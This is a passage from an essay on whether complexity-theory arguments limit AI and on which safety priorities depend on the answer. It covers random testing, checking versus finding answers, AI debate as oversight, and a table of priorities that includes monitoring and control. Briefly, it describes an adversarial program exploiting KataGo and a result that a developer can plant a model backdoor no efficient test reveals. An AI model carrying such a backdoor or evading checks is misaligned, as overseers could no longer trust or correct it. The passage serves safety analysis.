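Nayebi also warns that random testing can miss rare but dangerous situations. If a system fails disastrously in one in ten million situations, a million random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of finding the failure. Testers should therefore concentrate on the situations where a failure would do the most damage.

Like the Ingenia Theorem, these results are limited because they only show that the worst cases are hard. The circuit theorem covers every network of a certain type, including networks that nobody would train, and Nayebi's bound holds for some sets of beliefs and objectives but not all. Anyone who discounts the Ingenia Theorem because human behaviour may be an easy case should accept that trained networks and real disagreements may be easy too. Someone who thinks that worst-case hardness rules out human-like AI should also expect little from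 attempts to explain neural networks.

The one good reason to treat safety differently is that an opponent may deliberately choose the worst case. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat Wang's program. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, if digital signatures are secure, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a model that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal. Worst-case results therefore matter more for security than for forecasts of what AI can do on ordinary inputs.

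### Checking can be easier than finding

People who oversee AI have an advantage because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that physicists took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics but can now teach it to undergraduates. Similarly, an AI could write a program together with a proof that the program is secure, and a proof checker such as Lean could verify the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

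This advantage depends on the question. If a safety-critical program has 100 on-off settings and one combination makes it fail, an AI can name that combination and a tester can confirm the failure at once. If the AI says that no combination causes a failure, there may be no short proof of this, just as there may be no short proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. The people in charge also need to define "failure" precisely, which is easier for a leaked password than for bad advice.

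In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to check more kinds of claims. One AI defends an answer, a second looks for flaws in it, and a person judges the result. If the first AI says that a program is safe, the second only has to point to one failure. In theory, debate could let a judge with limited time settle questions well beyond NP. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and real debaters could both miss the same flaw.

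### Which priorities depend on the answer?

A complexity argument can lower only the part of a risk estimate that depends on human-level AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6 percent, with 4 points coming from systems that outperform people at most tasks and 2 from weaker systems. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a sound argument rules out the stronger systems, her total falls to 5.6 percent. If she became certain of the argument, her total would still be 2 percent.

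The table compares priorities in these two cases. "Sound" here means that complexity rules out human-level AI for the foreseeable future. The Ingenia Theorem would not establish this even if it applied to people.

| Priority | If the arguments are sound | If the arguments fail | Does it depend on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending software against AI-assisted attacks | Stands, because weak systems can already help attackers | Stands, and becomes more urgent as AI improves | No |
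| Monitoring AI agents and reporting incidents | Stands, because systems will keep failing in ways people do not | Stands, because more capable agents can do more damage | No |
| Protecting human skills in schools and hospitals | Stands, because people must step in when AI fails | Stands, because people may rely on AI even more | No |
| Building tools to check AI's work | Stands | Stands, especially where people can no longer do the work themselves | No |
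| Testing AI thoroughly before it replaces people | Becomes more important, since any apparent match is a decoy | Stands, though some systems may pass | Partly |
| Explaining how neural networks work | Stands for the systems in use, with modest questions | Becomes more important as people hand over more decisions | Partly |
| Keeping control of systems that outperform people at most work | Loses most of its urgency | Becomes a central priority | Yes |
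| Preparing for AI that rapidly improves itself | Loses most of its urgency | Stands, with an urgency that depends on how hard each improvement is | Yes |
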